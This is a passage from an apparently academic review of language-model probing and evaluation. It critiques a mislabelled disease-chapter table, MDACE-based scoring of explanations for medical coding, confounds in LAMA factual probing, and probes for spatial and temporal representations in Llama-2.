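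The official list puts diseases of the nervous system and the sense organs in a single chapter, 320–389. The paper lists the sense organs separately, under the next range, 390–459, which belongs to the circulatory system. Every later name is therefore paired with the range of the chapter after it, and the last official chapter, injury and poisoning, has no entry.

| Letter | Name in the paper | Range in the paper | Official chapter for that range | Notes |
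| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F | Nervous system | 320–389 | Nervous system and sense organs | 568 |
| G | Sense organs | 390–459 | Circulatory system | 89 |
| H | Circulatory system | 460–519 | Respiratory system | 1,000 |
| I | Respiratory system | 520–579 | Digestive system | 1,000 |
| J | Digestive system | 580–629 | Genitourinary system | 897 |
| K | Genitourinary system | 630–679 | Pregnancy and childbirth | 734 |
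| L | Pregnancy and childbirth | 680–709 | Skin | 124 |
| M | Skin | 710–739 | Musculoskeletal system | 203 |
| N | Musculoskeletal system | 740–759 | Congenital anomalies | 456 |
| O | Congenital anomalies | 760–779 | Perinatal conditions | 78 |
| P | Perinatal conditions | 780–799 | Symptoms and ill-defined conditions | 198 |
| Q | Symptoms and ill-defined conditions | 800–999 | Injury and poisoning | 785 |

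The note counts are also wrong. Including the 3,085 notes under letters A to E, they add up to 9,217, which is 600 more than the stated total of 8,617.

It is unclear from the paper whether the mistake is only in print or also affected the labels. If a program sorted the notes by code range, the 17 groups would still be the official chapters under the wrong names. The AUCs would be the same, because a probe learns to separate groups whatever they are called, but the "circulatory" result would really be about lungs. The AUCs would differ only if the program had changed the contents of the groups, for example by leaving out injuries.

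The multiple-choice task is more vulnerable because the prompt contains the same mismatched names and ranges. A heart attack, for example, has the code 410, so the correct answer is H by name but G by number. A patient with a broken hip has no correct option by name. Even if the labels are right, contradictory options could make a model less certain, and some of the steering effect could come from resolving that uncertainty.

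The reported results give some clues about the labels. Liu and colleagues counted 4,890 MIMIC-IV admissions under three common circulatory codes, though these were ICD-10 codes. It would be very odd if the same hospital had only 89 notes in the whole ICD-9 circulatory range, so the 89 notes probably concern eyes and ears, as the name suggests. But the 198 notes under perinatal conditions fit the code range better than the name, because perinatal codes are for newborns and MIMIC-IV is a dataset of adults.

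If the labels followed the ranges, a model that always answered by name could be right only for letters A to F, which have 40% of the 9,217 notes in the chapter counts. If it also chose Q for every injury, it could be right for 48%. Qwen3.5-27B gave the correct letter an average probability of 0.581, so either the labels at least mostly follow the names, or this model used the ranges.

The supplementary code should show which letter a stay with diagnosis code 410 receives, which would settle the matter. The answer also affects the paper's later study with clinicians, which tracked the "musculoskeletal" direction. If the labels followed the ranges, that direction represented congenital anomalies.

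### Does a stated diagnosis count as a represented one?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues could reply that a model still has to represent a diagnosis that is stated in its input. The words "acute myocardial infarction" don't contain the word "circulatory", so to answer the multiple-choice question, the model must identify an infarction as a kind of heart disease and carry that information to the point where it produces a letter. A text that states the diagnosis is therefore as good for testing whether a model has a concept of circulatory disease as one from which the model must infer it.

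This reply is correct about the weaker claim, that models have internal directions for broad categories of disease. It doesn't support the stronger claim, that these directions respond to a patient's clinical situation and not to vocabulary, because a model could sort disease names perfectly and still be unable to recognise a heart attack described without being named.

The transfer test is the best additional evidence for the weaker claim. Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied the Qwen directions, without refitting them, to text from a collection of patient questions and got AUCs from 0.630 to 0.815. Measured as AUC above 0.5, the directions retained 45% to 86% of their separability, so they can't depend entirely on the layout of a discharge summary, such as a diagnosis heading. They could still depend on disease names and related terms, which also occur in questions about patients. Vaidyanathan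 and colleagues don't name the collection or explain how its texts got their chapter labels, so it is hard to know how often the texts stated a diagnosis.

The percentages also depend on the score used for comparison. The 76% retention figure for II-Medical-8B compares its AUC of 0.646 with 0.691 on the original notes. Elsewhere the paper gives this model a held-out AUC of 0.881, which would lower retention to 38%. The two comparison scores probably come from different measurements, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

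The study with clinicians did not use discharge summaries. A surgeon and a medical student compared pairs of answers that Qwen3.5-27B had written in orthopaedic conversations, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues predicted that they would prefer the answer with the stronger musculoskeletal signal. Excluding ties, the prediction was right for 55.7% of the judgments, which could easily be chance, and for 38 of the 50 judgments where the signals differed most. The second result is encouraging, but the two raters judged the same pairs, so the 50 judgments are not independent. An answer could also have a stronger signal just because it stayed on the subject, and clinicians would prefer such an answer anyway.

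There is independent evidence that language models can infer diagnoses. Schwethelm and colleagues tested models on 10,000 MIMIC-IV cases, where the models had to ask for parts of the history, examinations and test results before naming one of 19 conditions. The larger models were right in 82% to 88% of cases. Some models could therefore plausibly have internal directions that track an inferred diagnosis, but the AUCs from complete discharge summaries don't show whether these are the directions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found.

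The evidence supports the claim that the chapters are decodable, since the activations separate them well in new notes and, for the one model tested, in new patients. The claim that the models represent broad categories of disease is plausible and is supported by the transfer and steering results, but it needs a comparison with a bag-of-words baseline. The claim that the models use the directions holds for the Qwen models in the sense that pushing along a chapter's direction makes that chapter's answer more likely. For several of the Gemma models, the effect is too small or too close to that of a random push to support the claim. The claim that the directions respond to the clinical situation and not to vocabulary remains unproven. The results from Liu and colleagues suggest that the directions might pass a test on notes without the diagnosis section, but that a classifier based on word counts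 might pass it too.

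## Scoring explanations of code assignments against evidence marked by coders

When software suggests a billing code, the coder who reviews it wants to see which words in the note support it. Feature attribution methods try to supply those words by scoring every word's influence on the model's output and presenting the highest-scoring ones as the explanation. Researchers can compare these explanations with passages that a person chose. This tests whether an explanation would satisfy a coder, but a satisfying explanation can still be wrong about how the model reached its answer.

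### One physician's ratings

In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) trained CAML, a network that predicts ICD-9 codes from MIMIC-III discharge summaries. For each code, CAML assigns an attention weight to every position in the note and predicts from the weighted average of what it computed at those positions. The position with the largest weight serves as the explanation.

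The researchers drew 100 predicted codes at random and showed a physician snippets from four methods, without saying which method had produced each one. Each snippet contained the four words that a method ranked highest, with five words of context on either side. The physician selected every snippet that adequately explained the code and could mark some as highly informative.

| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
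| --- | --- | --- |
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| Matching the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression weights | 41 | 18 |
| A convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

Description matching finds the four words in the note that most resemble the official name of the code. It did about as well as CAML's attention, even though it doesn't use a prediction model. Mullenbach and colleagues point out that it had an unfair advantage because they left out cases where the description and the note had no words in common. But the result still means that a physician's approval doesn't show whether a method explains the model or just searches the text. The small gaps between the top methods also mean little, because the evaluation used one rater and 100 codes.

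Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022) also used human raters in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*, and found that attention-based highlights were better than those from a simpler model trained to imitate the original. Every study of this kind needs new ratings for each new method, but a dataset with the evidence already marked avoids this.

### The MDACE dataset

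For *MDACE*, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) hired two teams of two professional coders to mark evidence in MIMIC-III charts. The inpatient team coded for the hospital's bill, and the professional-fee team coded for the bills for clinicians' own work. The 52 professional-fee charts are among the 302 inpatient ones.

| | Inpatient | Professional fee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charts | 302 | 52 |
| Evidence to mark | Enough to support each code | All of it |
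| Marked passages | 3,934 | 5,563 |
| Agreement at first | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Agreement after review | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Under the guidelines, coders were to work as they would in real life, marking the text once they were comfortable with a code and then moving on. They coded each chart from scratch in ICD-10, with the hospital's original codes available for reference, and Cheng and colleagues converted the results to ICD-9. The marked passages average about two words.

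The agreement figures are values of Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They come from only three charts per team, which both members marked independently before the main work began. The coders then discussed their disagreements, and a supervisor settled any that remained. The 0.97 therefore measures agreement after discussion, and 0.53 better indicates how closely two coders agree when they work alone. *Code Like Humans* (2025), which uses MDACE to evaluate language models as medical coders, reports only the figures from after discussion.

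Many of the initial disagreements were about where to mark the evidence. One coder supported the code for cardiac arrest with "asystole" in the discharge summary, while the other used "cardiac arrest" in a consultation note. Cheng and colleagues argue that such cases should count as agreements. That is reasonable for judging whether the chart supports the code, but explanation scores usually depend on the exact position of the words.

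The teams also disagreed with the hospital about which codes applied. The inpatient coders confirmed only 45.1% of the codes the hospital had assigned to these charts and added about 3.5 new ones per chart. Missing surgical notes explain about a third of the unconfirmed codes, and changes in coding rules may explain others. MDACE contains no evidence for the codes its coders did not confirm.

### Scoring the overlap

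Let M be the set of words that an explanation highlights and H the set that the coder marked. The usual scores are

precision = |M ∩ H| / |M|

recall = |M ∩ H| / |H|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A word counts as a match only if it is the same word in the same place. (In practice the units are tokens, which can be parts of words.) Consider an invented note:

> History of atrial fibrillation. In atrial fibrillation on arrival, started on apixaban. Discharge diagnosis: atrial fibrillation.

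Apixaban is a drug that prevents blood clots. The coder marks the first "atrial fibrillation" and moves on.

| Words highlighted by the explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if position is ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First "atrial fibrillation" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third "atrial fibrillation" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| "apixaban" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

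If the model cites the discharge diagnosis, its explanation scores zero, although a coder would accept it. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report a score that ignores position and counts any word that matches the marked text. This raised their best method's F1 from 43.0% to 56.8%. But the score also ignores context, so "hr" can match whether it means "hour" or "heart rate", and "atrial fibrillation" would match even in a sentence saying that the patient does not have it.

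In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) found the same problem when they examined two coding models on MDACE. The better one highlighted at least one marked token in roughly 80% of cases. When an explanation shared no tokens with the coder's evidence, the two still meant the same thing about half the time (46% for one model and 53% for the other). Two of the researchers judged this with only basic medical knowledge and without looking at the context, so these percentages are rough. The models also tended to highlight repetitions, such as "hypertension" in four places.

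The professional-fee team's evidence often omits some of what the inpatient team marked, even though the professional-fee team was supposed to mark every mention. Beckh and colleagues looked at notes that both teams had marked and found 331 cases in which the teams assigned the same code. The professional-fee team's evidence contained all of the inpatient team's evidence in only 55 of these. Beckh and colleagues also warn against training on one team's charts and testing on the other's, because the same documents would then appear in both sets.

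Neither version of F1 depends on which words the model used. If the model assigned the code for atrial fibrillation entirely because of "apixaban", the only correct explanation would score 0, while a program that always highlighted the first mention of the disease would score 1 without using the model.

### Evidence for a bill and evidence used by a model

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. Overlap with a coder's marks measures plausibility. Coders look for text that justifies a bill, and any one of several passages may be enough. A model may have used all of them, or something no coder would accept.

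Beckh and colleagues found explanations that included drugs, such as acyclovir for shingles. They suggest that a drug given after the diagnosis has no explanatory power. This is true of the coding decision, since a prescription alone doesn't justify a diagnosis code. But if the model did respond to "acyclovir", an explanation that omits the drug misrepresents the model. It also hides a possible source of label leakage, because the doctor prescribed the drug after making the diagnosis.

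To test faithfulness, researchers change the input and watch the prediction. Comprehensiveness measures how far the probability of a code falls when they delete the highlighted words, and a large fall is good. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when they keep only those words, and a small fall is good. (This is different from the "sufficient" evidence in MDACE, which means enough for a coder.)

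Repeated diagnoses complicate the deletion test. If a note mentions atrial fibrillation three times and the model uses all three mentions, deleting one may leave the code's predicted probability high. The explanation would then look unfaithful even though it named words that the model used. Deletion can also produce text unlike anything in the training data, and the model may respond to how unusual the text is.

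Tests on MDACE usually score explanations for every code with marked evidence, even if the model did not predict it. In the study by Beckh and colleagues, the better model had failed to predict the code in 212 of the 586 cases (36%). When a model predicts a code wrongly, there is no marked evidence to compare with, so the explanation gets no score. Reviewers most need these explanations to be faithful, because they could help expose the mistake.

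### Explanations without marked evidence

Marking evidence is expensive. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Maistro and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to match the quality of a model trained on marked evidence without training on the marks. They used one transformer architecture, which predicts ICD-9 codes from discharge summaries. They trained it in five ways, with ten random seeds each, and tested the explanations on 61 summaries from MDACE.

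Their explanation method, AttInGrad, multiplies two scores for each token n and code j:

score = A × ‖x ⊙ ∂f/∂x‖

A is the attention weight that code j gives to token n, x is the list of numbers that represents the token, and f is the model's output for the code. The second factor, input-times-gradient, estimates how sensitive the output is to that token. A token scores high only if both factors are high.

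| Training | Explanation method | F1 (± standard deviation over seeds) | Explanations with no words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codes only | Attention | 36.6 ± 5.3% | 21.1% |
| Codes and marked evidence | Attention | 42.2 ± 3.7% | 13.5% |
| Codes only | Input-times-gradient | 31.6 ± 1.2% | 9.5% |
| Codes only | AttInGrad | 41.5 ± 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Codes only, with token masking | AttInGrad | 41.9 ± 3.4% | 2.8% |

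Token masking trains the model to make its predictions from few tokens. Edin and colleagues combine masking with AttInGrad, and the combination did about as well as training on marked evidence. Nearly all of the gain in F1 came from AttInGrad, with masking adding only 0.4 points. The approach still needs some marked evidence, because Edin and colleagues used 60 marked summaries to choose the score above which a token counts as highlighted.

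AttInGrad, which combines attention with input-times-gradient, did better than attention alone on both deletion tests, with or without training on marked evidence. The more plausible method was not always the more faithful one. Input-times-gradient alone had an F1 about ten points below AttInGrad's but did slightly better on sufficiency.

Ignoring punctuation could improve an explanation's overlap score without making the explanation more faithful. Attention often favoured tokens without letters or digits, such as asterisks and line breaks. These made up 32.2% of the test tokens but only 5.8% of those in the marked evidence. When Edin and colleagues set the scores of these tokens to zero, the F1 for attention rose from 36.5% to 40.2%, although the model had not changed. They suspect that the network stores information about nearby words at these positions and that its last layer reads it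 from there. If so, the original highlights on these tokens partly showed where the last layer gets its information, and removing them made the explanation look better to a person.

Training on marked evidence improved explanations based on attention but made little difference to those based on gradients (32.0% against 31.6% for input-times-gradient). Edin and colleagues therefore think that it mostly corrects the attention weights and may not make the model rely on better evidence. They recommend making explanations more faithful first, because a plausible explanation of a model that relies on irrelevant words must misrepresent how the model works.

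### What a highlighted "and" may contain

Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, looked inside meaningless tokens instead of filtering them out. In one of their examples, attention highlighted the word "and" for the code for postoperative wound infection. They trained sparse autoencoders on the internal token representations of a medical coding model with 110 million parameters, using 38,427 MIMIC-III notes for training and 8,750 for evaluation. (They call this dictionary learning, because it produces a dictionary of features.)

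To connect a feature to diagnosis codes, they subtracted it from a token's representation and measured how each code's probability changed:

x′ = x − fᵢhᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i and hᵢ is its direction. The codes whose probabilities fell most became the feature's entry in the dictionary. The dictionary linked the highlighted "and" to a feature for wounds that fail to heal, which suggests that the model had stored information from the surrounding text at that word. Highlighting such an "and" would normally count as an error on MDACE.

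Wu and colleagues then tested stop words (common words such as "and") that attention had ranked as highly relevant to a code. For 91% of them, the code was among the top ten for at least one of the word's most active features. This beat every baseline, including a random encoder.

The 91% is less impressive than it sounds because a word can have several highly active features, each with ten codes. Wu and colleagues also seem to have built the dictionary from the same 8,000 test notes that supplied the stop words. If so, a word's own deletion results could have helped put the right code in the dictionary. A stronger test would build the dictionary from one set of patients and look up stop words from another. The subtraction experiments are better evidence that the model uses the features. Removing features from the highlighted tokens substantially lowered the probability of the code in question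 and had little effect on the probabilities of other codes, and the ratio between these effects was better than for any baseline.

### Explanations that leak the answer

An explanation can mislead even if every highlighted word influenced the model. Jethani and colleagues study class-dependent methods, which compute a different explanation for each class. Many popular methods, including LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, work this way. Such a method can give high scores to the evidence for a class and low scores to the evidence against it. A reader who sees only the top-scoring words will then think the class is more likely than it is. In one of their examples, a discharge summary gives a patient a 55% chance of readmission, but leaving out "denies" from "denies chest pain" makes the chance look like 80%.

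Suppose the odds of pneumonia start at 1:1. A cough doubles them, a shadow on an X-ray multiplies them by four, and a clear CT scan divides them by eight. A note with all three findings leaves the odds at 1:1, a probability of 50%. An explanation may highlight two of the three.

| Findings highlighted | Apparent probability of pneumonia |
| --- | --- |
| Cough and X-ray, to explain "pneumonia" | 89% |
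| CT scan and cough, to explain "no pneumonia" | 20% |
| X-ray and CT scan, to stay closest to the full note | 33% |

If the method receives the true class, the explanation can predict that class better than the full input does. Jethani and colleagues prove that this is possible for class-dependent methods, and that on average it can't happen if the explanation depends only on the input. Giving the method the model's predicted class instead avoids revealing the true one, but the explanation can still exaggerate the model's confidence in its prediction.

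Their alternative, which they call distribution-aware, looks for features that preserve the probabilities of all the classes. Their version gives a subset s of the features the value

v(s) = −KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | xₛ))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probabilities based on the subset are from those based on the full input x, and is zero when they are the same. SHAP-KL scores each feature by its average contribution to this value across many subsets, and a faster version trains a network to estimate the scores. In the pneumonia example, the X-ray and CT scan together have the highest value of the three pairs.

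Jethani and colleagues compared seven class-dependent methods with three distribution-aware ones on heart recordings, retinal photographs and MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, though two of the methods had no results on the summaries. They kept only the top-ranked part of each input and used a separate model, trained on partly hidden inputs, to estimate the probability of the true class. They repeated this for different amounts of input and averaged the log probabilities, so scores closer to zero are better.

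On all three datasets, many of the class-dependent methods, when given the true class, did better with part of the input than the separate model did with all of it. SHAP-KL and its faster version exceeded the full-input result in only two cases, and only slightly. The proof rules out a leak in those cases, so the excess must come from errors in the separate model. The class-dependent methods exceeded the full-input result by more, so model error probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

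The advantage was much less clear when class-dependent methods received only the predicted class:

| Data and task | Best distribution-aware score | Best class-dependent score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heart recordings: a conduction fault | −0.068 | −0.069 |
| Retinal photographs: eye disease caused by diabetes | −1.400 | −1.443 |
| Discharge summaries: readmission within 30 days | −0.618 | −0.614 |

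The 95% intervals for these pairs overlap except on the retinal photographs. REAL-X, the best distribution-aware method on the heart recordings, was second worst of all ten methods on the photographs. Jethani and colleagues note that none of the three methods directly optimises the score in this comparison. They also accept that class-dependent methods are useful for finding what raises or lowers the probability of a particular class.

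A medical coder similarly wants to know what supports a given code. But tests on MDACE take the code from the answer key, even when the model did not predict it, so the explanation method receives the true label. The coders also marked only supporting evidence. If a note says "possible pneumonia" on the first day and "pneumonia ruled out" on the third, an explanation for the pneumonia code that highlights only the first phrase can look convincing.

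Jethani and colleagues did not test AttInGrad, and the leak might take a different form in that method. AttInGrad depends on the code, but it uses only the size of the gradient term, not its sign, so a word that lowers the code's probability can score as highly as one that raises it. If "ruled out" received a high score for that reason, the explanation would be more informative about the model but would overlap less with the coder's marks.

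## Testing language models for facts taken from Wikidata

Researchers build tests from Wikidata, a free database edited by volunteers. It stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). A program can turn each triple into a question with one recorded answer. But a model can often give that answer without having stored the fact, because the subject's name suggests it or because most subjects in the test have the same answer.

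### From a triple to a blank

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced LAMA (Language Model Analysis), the test on which most of this research builds, in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They wrote one sentence pattern, or prompt, for each relation, filled in the subject and left a blank for the object, as in "Dante was born in ___". The model then ranked about 21,000 candidate words for the blank. If the recorded object came first, they counted the fact as known to the model.

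The largest part of LAMA has 34,039 Wikidata facts in 41 relations. BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, had the best results. On average across the relations, its base version gave the recorded answer for 31.1% of the facts and its large version for 32.3%. Petroni and colleagues treated such scores as a lower bound on a model's factual knowledge, because a different wording might have produced more correct answers.

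Petroni and colleagues also scored a guesser that always gives the most common answer for each relation, whatever the subject. It averaged 22.0%, only about ten points below BERT, but the gap varies widely between relations. For capital cities, where answers seldom repeat, BERT-base scored 68.0% and the guesser 1.8%. The researchers also warned that BERT might have learned which subjects and objects occur together in text without understanding any sentence that states the fact.

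### Names that suggest the answer

Some LAMA questions contain their own answer, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". In others, the name only hints at the answer. Most people would correctly guess that Tommy Nilsson's native language is Swedish, even if they had never heard of him.

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) showed how much BERT relies on such hints. BERT correctly predicted French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but predicted Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding surname. Someone who knew nothing about either man could give the same two answers by guessing from their names, and would get one right.

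They then removed the questions with helpful names in two steps. First, they deleted every question whose answer appears in the subject's name, which removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. Second, for relations such as native language, nationality and place of birth, they tested BERT on each part of a person's name separately, with sentences like "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". If the recorded answer was among BERT's top three predictions for either part, they deleted the original question. This removed 58% of the questions about native language. They called the remaining set LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

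The comparison model is a version of BERT that receives a list of numbers instead of a name. The numbers represent the particular person or thing and are learned from the links and surrounding words in Wikipedia.

| Questions | BERT-base, given the name | BERT-base, given the Wikipedia numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 29.2% | 29.1% |
| Without answers contained in the name | 22.3% | 29.2% |
| Also without revealing personal names (LAMA-UHN) | 20.2% | 28.2% |

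BERT lost nine points, almost a third of its score. The version without names lost less than one, so the remaining questions can't simply be harder for every model. (The first row is below the 31.1% reported earlier because it includes a second, smaller set of facts about births and deaths.)

The filter may also overstate the problem. It deletes a question about a famous person with a name typical of their nationality even if BERT has stored that nationality. It keeps questions where the name suggests a wrong answer, and because it uses BERT's own associations, it lowers BERT's score the most. The nine points therefore measure how much of the score could have come from names, and the amount that did may be smaller.

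### Answers that dominate a relation

In LAMA, 72% of the answers about continents are "Antarctica" and 60% of those about native languages are "French", according to Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*. These proportions reflect what volunteers entered in Wikidata and how the test selects facts, rather than real-world frequencies. Answers must be a single token, so "North America" and "South America" can't appear. Volunteers may also have more reason to enter the continent for an Antarctic glacier, which has no country, than for a French village.

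LAMA-UHN leaves out facts whose answers can be guessed from names, but some answers are still much more common than others. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, BERT with the original prompts scored 21.8% on the Wikidata part of LAMA-UHN, while always giving the most common answer for each relation scored 23.8%. BERT had no access to those answer frequencies, so its lower score doesn't mean that it had learned no facts. But the total score alone can't show that it had learned more than a fixed list of 41 answers, one per relation.

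In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of dominant answers. They built a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, from the same 41 relations but gave every answer within a relation the same number of questions. They ran BERT-large on both datasets.

| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions covered by the most common recorded answer | 22.0% | 1.7% |
| Questions covered by the five most common recorded answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
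| Questions covered by BERT's five most common predictions | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| BERT's accuracy | 30.4% | 16.5% |

BERT kept giving the same few answers even though they were now seldom right. Its predictions also changed little when Cao and colleagues hid the subject, leaving prompts such as "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, the distributions of answers with and without the subject had a correlation above 0.6.

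Cao and colleagues conclude that BERT's earlier success came mainly from prompts that happened to fit the answers in LAMA. Their results also support a more favourable interpretation. On WIKI-UNI, no fixed answer can score more than about 1.7%, and BERT scored ten times that. On LAMA, it scored only 1.4 times as much as the best fixed answer. BERT must therefore have used the subject for many WIKI-UNI questions, although it may have used only the subject's name, since Cao and colleagues did not filter out names that hint at the answer. BERT's lower accuracy on WIKI-UNI could also be partly due to more obscure subjects, because including rare answers as often as common ones changes which facts are tested.

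Adding a related passage to BERT's prompt did not solve the problem. Cao and colleagues found that accuracy rose mainly when the passage contained the answer.

### Prompts trained on other facts

Several groups wrote programs to search for better prompts, since a different wording might draw out more facts. The programs use Wikidata triples that don't appear in LAMA, and keep the wording with which the model gets the most triples right. This method seems safe if learning where Dante was born doesn't help predict where John Donne was born.

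Zhong and colleagues found that it does help. They fitted two simple classifiers to the training triples, without any language model. One always gave the most common answer in the training data and scored 17.3% on LAMA. The other, a bag-of-words baseline, also looked at the words w in the subject's name and chose the object o with the highest value of

P(o | relation) × P(o | w₁) × P(o | w₂) × …

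A model trained on Wikidata triples scored 24.6% on the test facts. For example, it learned that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and it got 59.6% of the membership facts right. The training and test data share no triples, but they share patterns because they come from the same database.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether prompts can pick up these patterns, using their search method, OptiPrompt. It replaces the words of a prompt with freely adjustable lists of numbers and tunes them on 800 training facts per relation. They ran it on BERT and on a copy of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. With the tuned prompts, BERT scored 50.8% on a slightly reduced version of LAMA, and the random copy scored 19.9%. On the question about continents, the random copy scored 72.3% by always answering "Antarctica", while the trained BERT scored 25.4%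 with the handwritten prompt.

AutoPrompt, an older search method that uses real words, got no correct answers from the random copy. With the trained model, it still exploited the training data. For the relation "position held", it placed the words "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated" between the person's name and the blank. BERT then answered "bishop" every time and scored 27.2%, because about 27% of the people in that part of LAMA were bishops. Even adding the word "a" to the handwritten prompt "has the position of ___" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%.

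To separate recall from learning, Zhong and colleagues split LAMA into easy and hard facts. They called a fact easy if any of three models predicted it correctly: the bag-of-words classifier, or either of two copies of BERT that were partly or fully randomised and then retrained on the training facts. They called the rest hard.

| Source of the prompts | 10,546 easy facts | 23,493 hard facts | All 34,039 facts |
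| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by hand | 41.5% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| LPAQA, which selects mined and paraphrased sentences | 47.0% | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt scored 26.7 points higher than the handwritten prompts on the easy facts but only 2.4 points higher on the hard ones, so most of its improvement probably came from the training data. OptiPrompt gained 8.7 points on the hard facts, which is better evidence that it retrieved more facts from BERT. But Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that other patterns in the training data might predict some of the hard facts too. A hard fact can also include a name that hints at the answer, as in one of their printed examples, "Apple Store Online is owned by Apple".

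The handwritten prompts also had faults. LAMA's citizenship prompt, for example, is "Jens Evensen is ___ citizen", with "Norway" as the expected answer, though an English speaker would say "Norwegian" or "a Norwegian". BERT scored 0% on this relation. Cao and colleagues note that the odd prompt "returned to ___" raised its accuracy to 43.6%, and they treat the gain as a case of fitting the answer distribution. Some of the gain may just come from using a prompt that a country's name completes grammatically.

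### Reading a map out of a model

Coordinates and dates are also facts in a database, but because they are numbers, researchers can test for them with a probe instead of a fill-in-the-blank prompt. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of places, people and works through Meta's Llama-2 models and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They trained linear probes on these activations to predict latitude and longitude, or a date.

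Most of the labels come from structured records. The coordinates of 39,585 places around the world come from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and the death years of 37,539 historical figures come from a biographical dataset linked to Wikidata. On held-out names, the probe for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, explained 91% of the variation in the places' coordinates (R² = 0.91) and 84% of the variation in death years. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have basic ingredients of a world model.

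About a quarter of the place names in the world dataset gave away their location by including a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed this to "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read the activations at "Iowa", but the activations at "County" can still contain information from earlier words. They also noticed that the UK has far more railway stations in the data than any other country, so a probe could learn to place anything called a station in Britain. Titles such as "Stephen King's It" include the creator, and they handled this leak well by keeping all of a creator's works on the same side of the train-test split.

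### What a random split rewards

Gurnee and Tegmark raise the main objection themselves. Suppose a model has no map but does have a separate direction in its activations for each country. A probe could then predict latitude with

latitude = Σ (1 if the place is in country c, otherwise 0) × (average latitude of c), summed over countries c.

The probe would get only the country from the model and would learn where each country is from the training labels. If the split is random, this also works on the test data, because nearly every country there appears in the training data too. The probe would place Lille and Marseille at the same point in the middle of France, but that error is small on a world map.

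The error from using group averages barely lowers R². Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated that giving every place the average coordinates of its true country yields an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the Llama-2 probes. Giving everyone the average death year for their true century yields an R² of 1.00 after rounding.

Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also held out whole blocks, such as one country or century at a time. For each name, they measured the error as the share of all names that the probe placed closer to that name's true position than the name itself. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. The table shows the results for the largest model.

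| Names | Block held out | Error with a random split | Error with the block held out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places in the world | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

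The error for the world's places more than doubled but stayed well below 0.5. The probes tended to put a held-out country in the right direction from the centre of the map but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe must learn to convert into degrees. They accept that the model could also have broader features, such as one for a region that covers several countries. A probe trained without Belgium could then place it near France and the Netherlands because the activations for all three are similar.

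Accuracy fell much less for dates, perhaps because the probe was already often wrong by about a century, the length of the gap in its training data. In Barenholtz's repetition with the smallest Llama-2 model, the median error for death years was 95 years even with a random split.

Barenholtz left much larger gaps in the training data. When he held out each of five continents in turn, the R² for places was negative for every model, which is worse than guessing the average. When he held out a fifth of the historical figures as one block of death years, the R² for Llama-2 was still 0.19. This test may be too strict for the claim that Gurnee and Tegmark made, because a probe that got the layout of Africa right but put the whole continent in the wrong place would have a very poor R².

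### A baseline without a language model

Barenholtz also tested how much of the map can be recovered from word use alone. He replaced the activations with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words each word tends to appear near. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on the same data. The R² was between 0.50 and 0.59 for coordinates and between 0.42 and 0.57 for death years. One reason the vectors predict coordinates is that the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places are closer to those of American universities.

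The smallest Llama-2 model did considerably better, with R² values of 0.88 and 0.78. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles distinguish between people or places that share a name. On the names that have such a vector, they closed most of the gap, reaching 0.79 for coordinates, against about 0.90 for Llama-2, and 0.80 for death years, against 0.82. These vectors had an advantage because Barenholtz supplied the correct article for each name and the labels also came largely from Wikipedia. The result still shows that a high R² doesn't require a network that processes the name in context.

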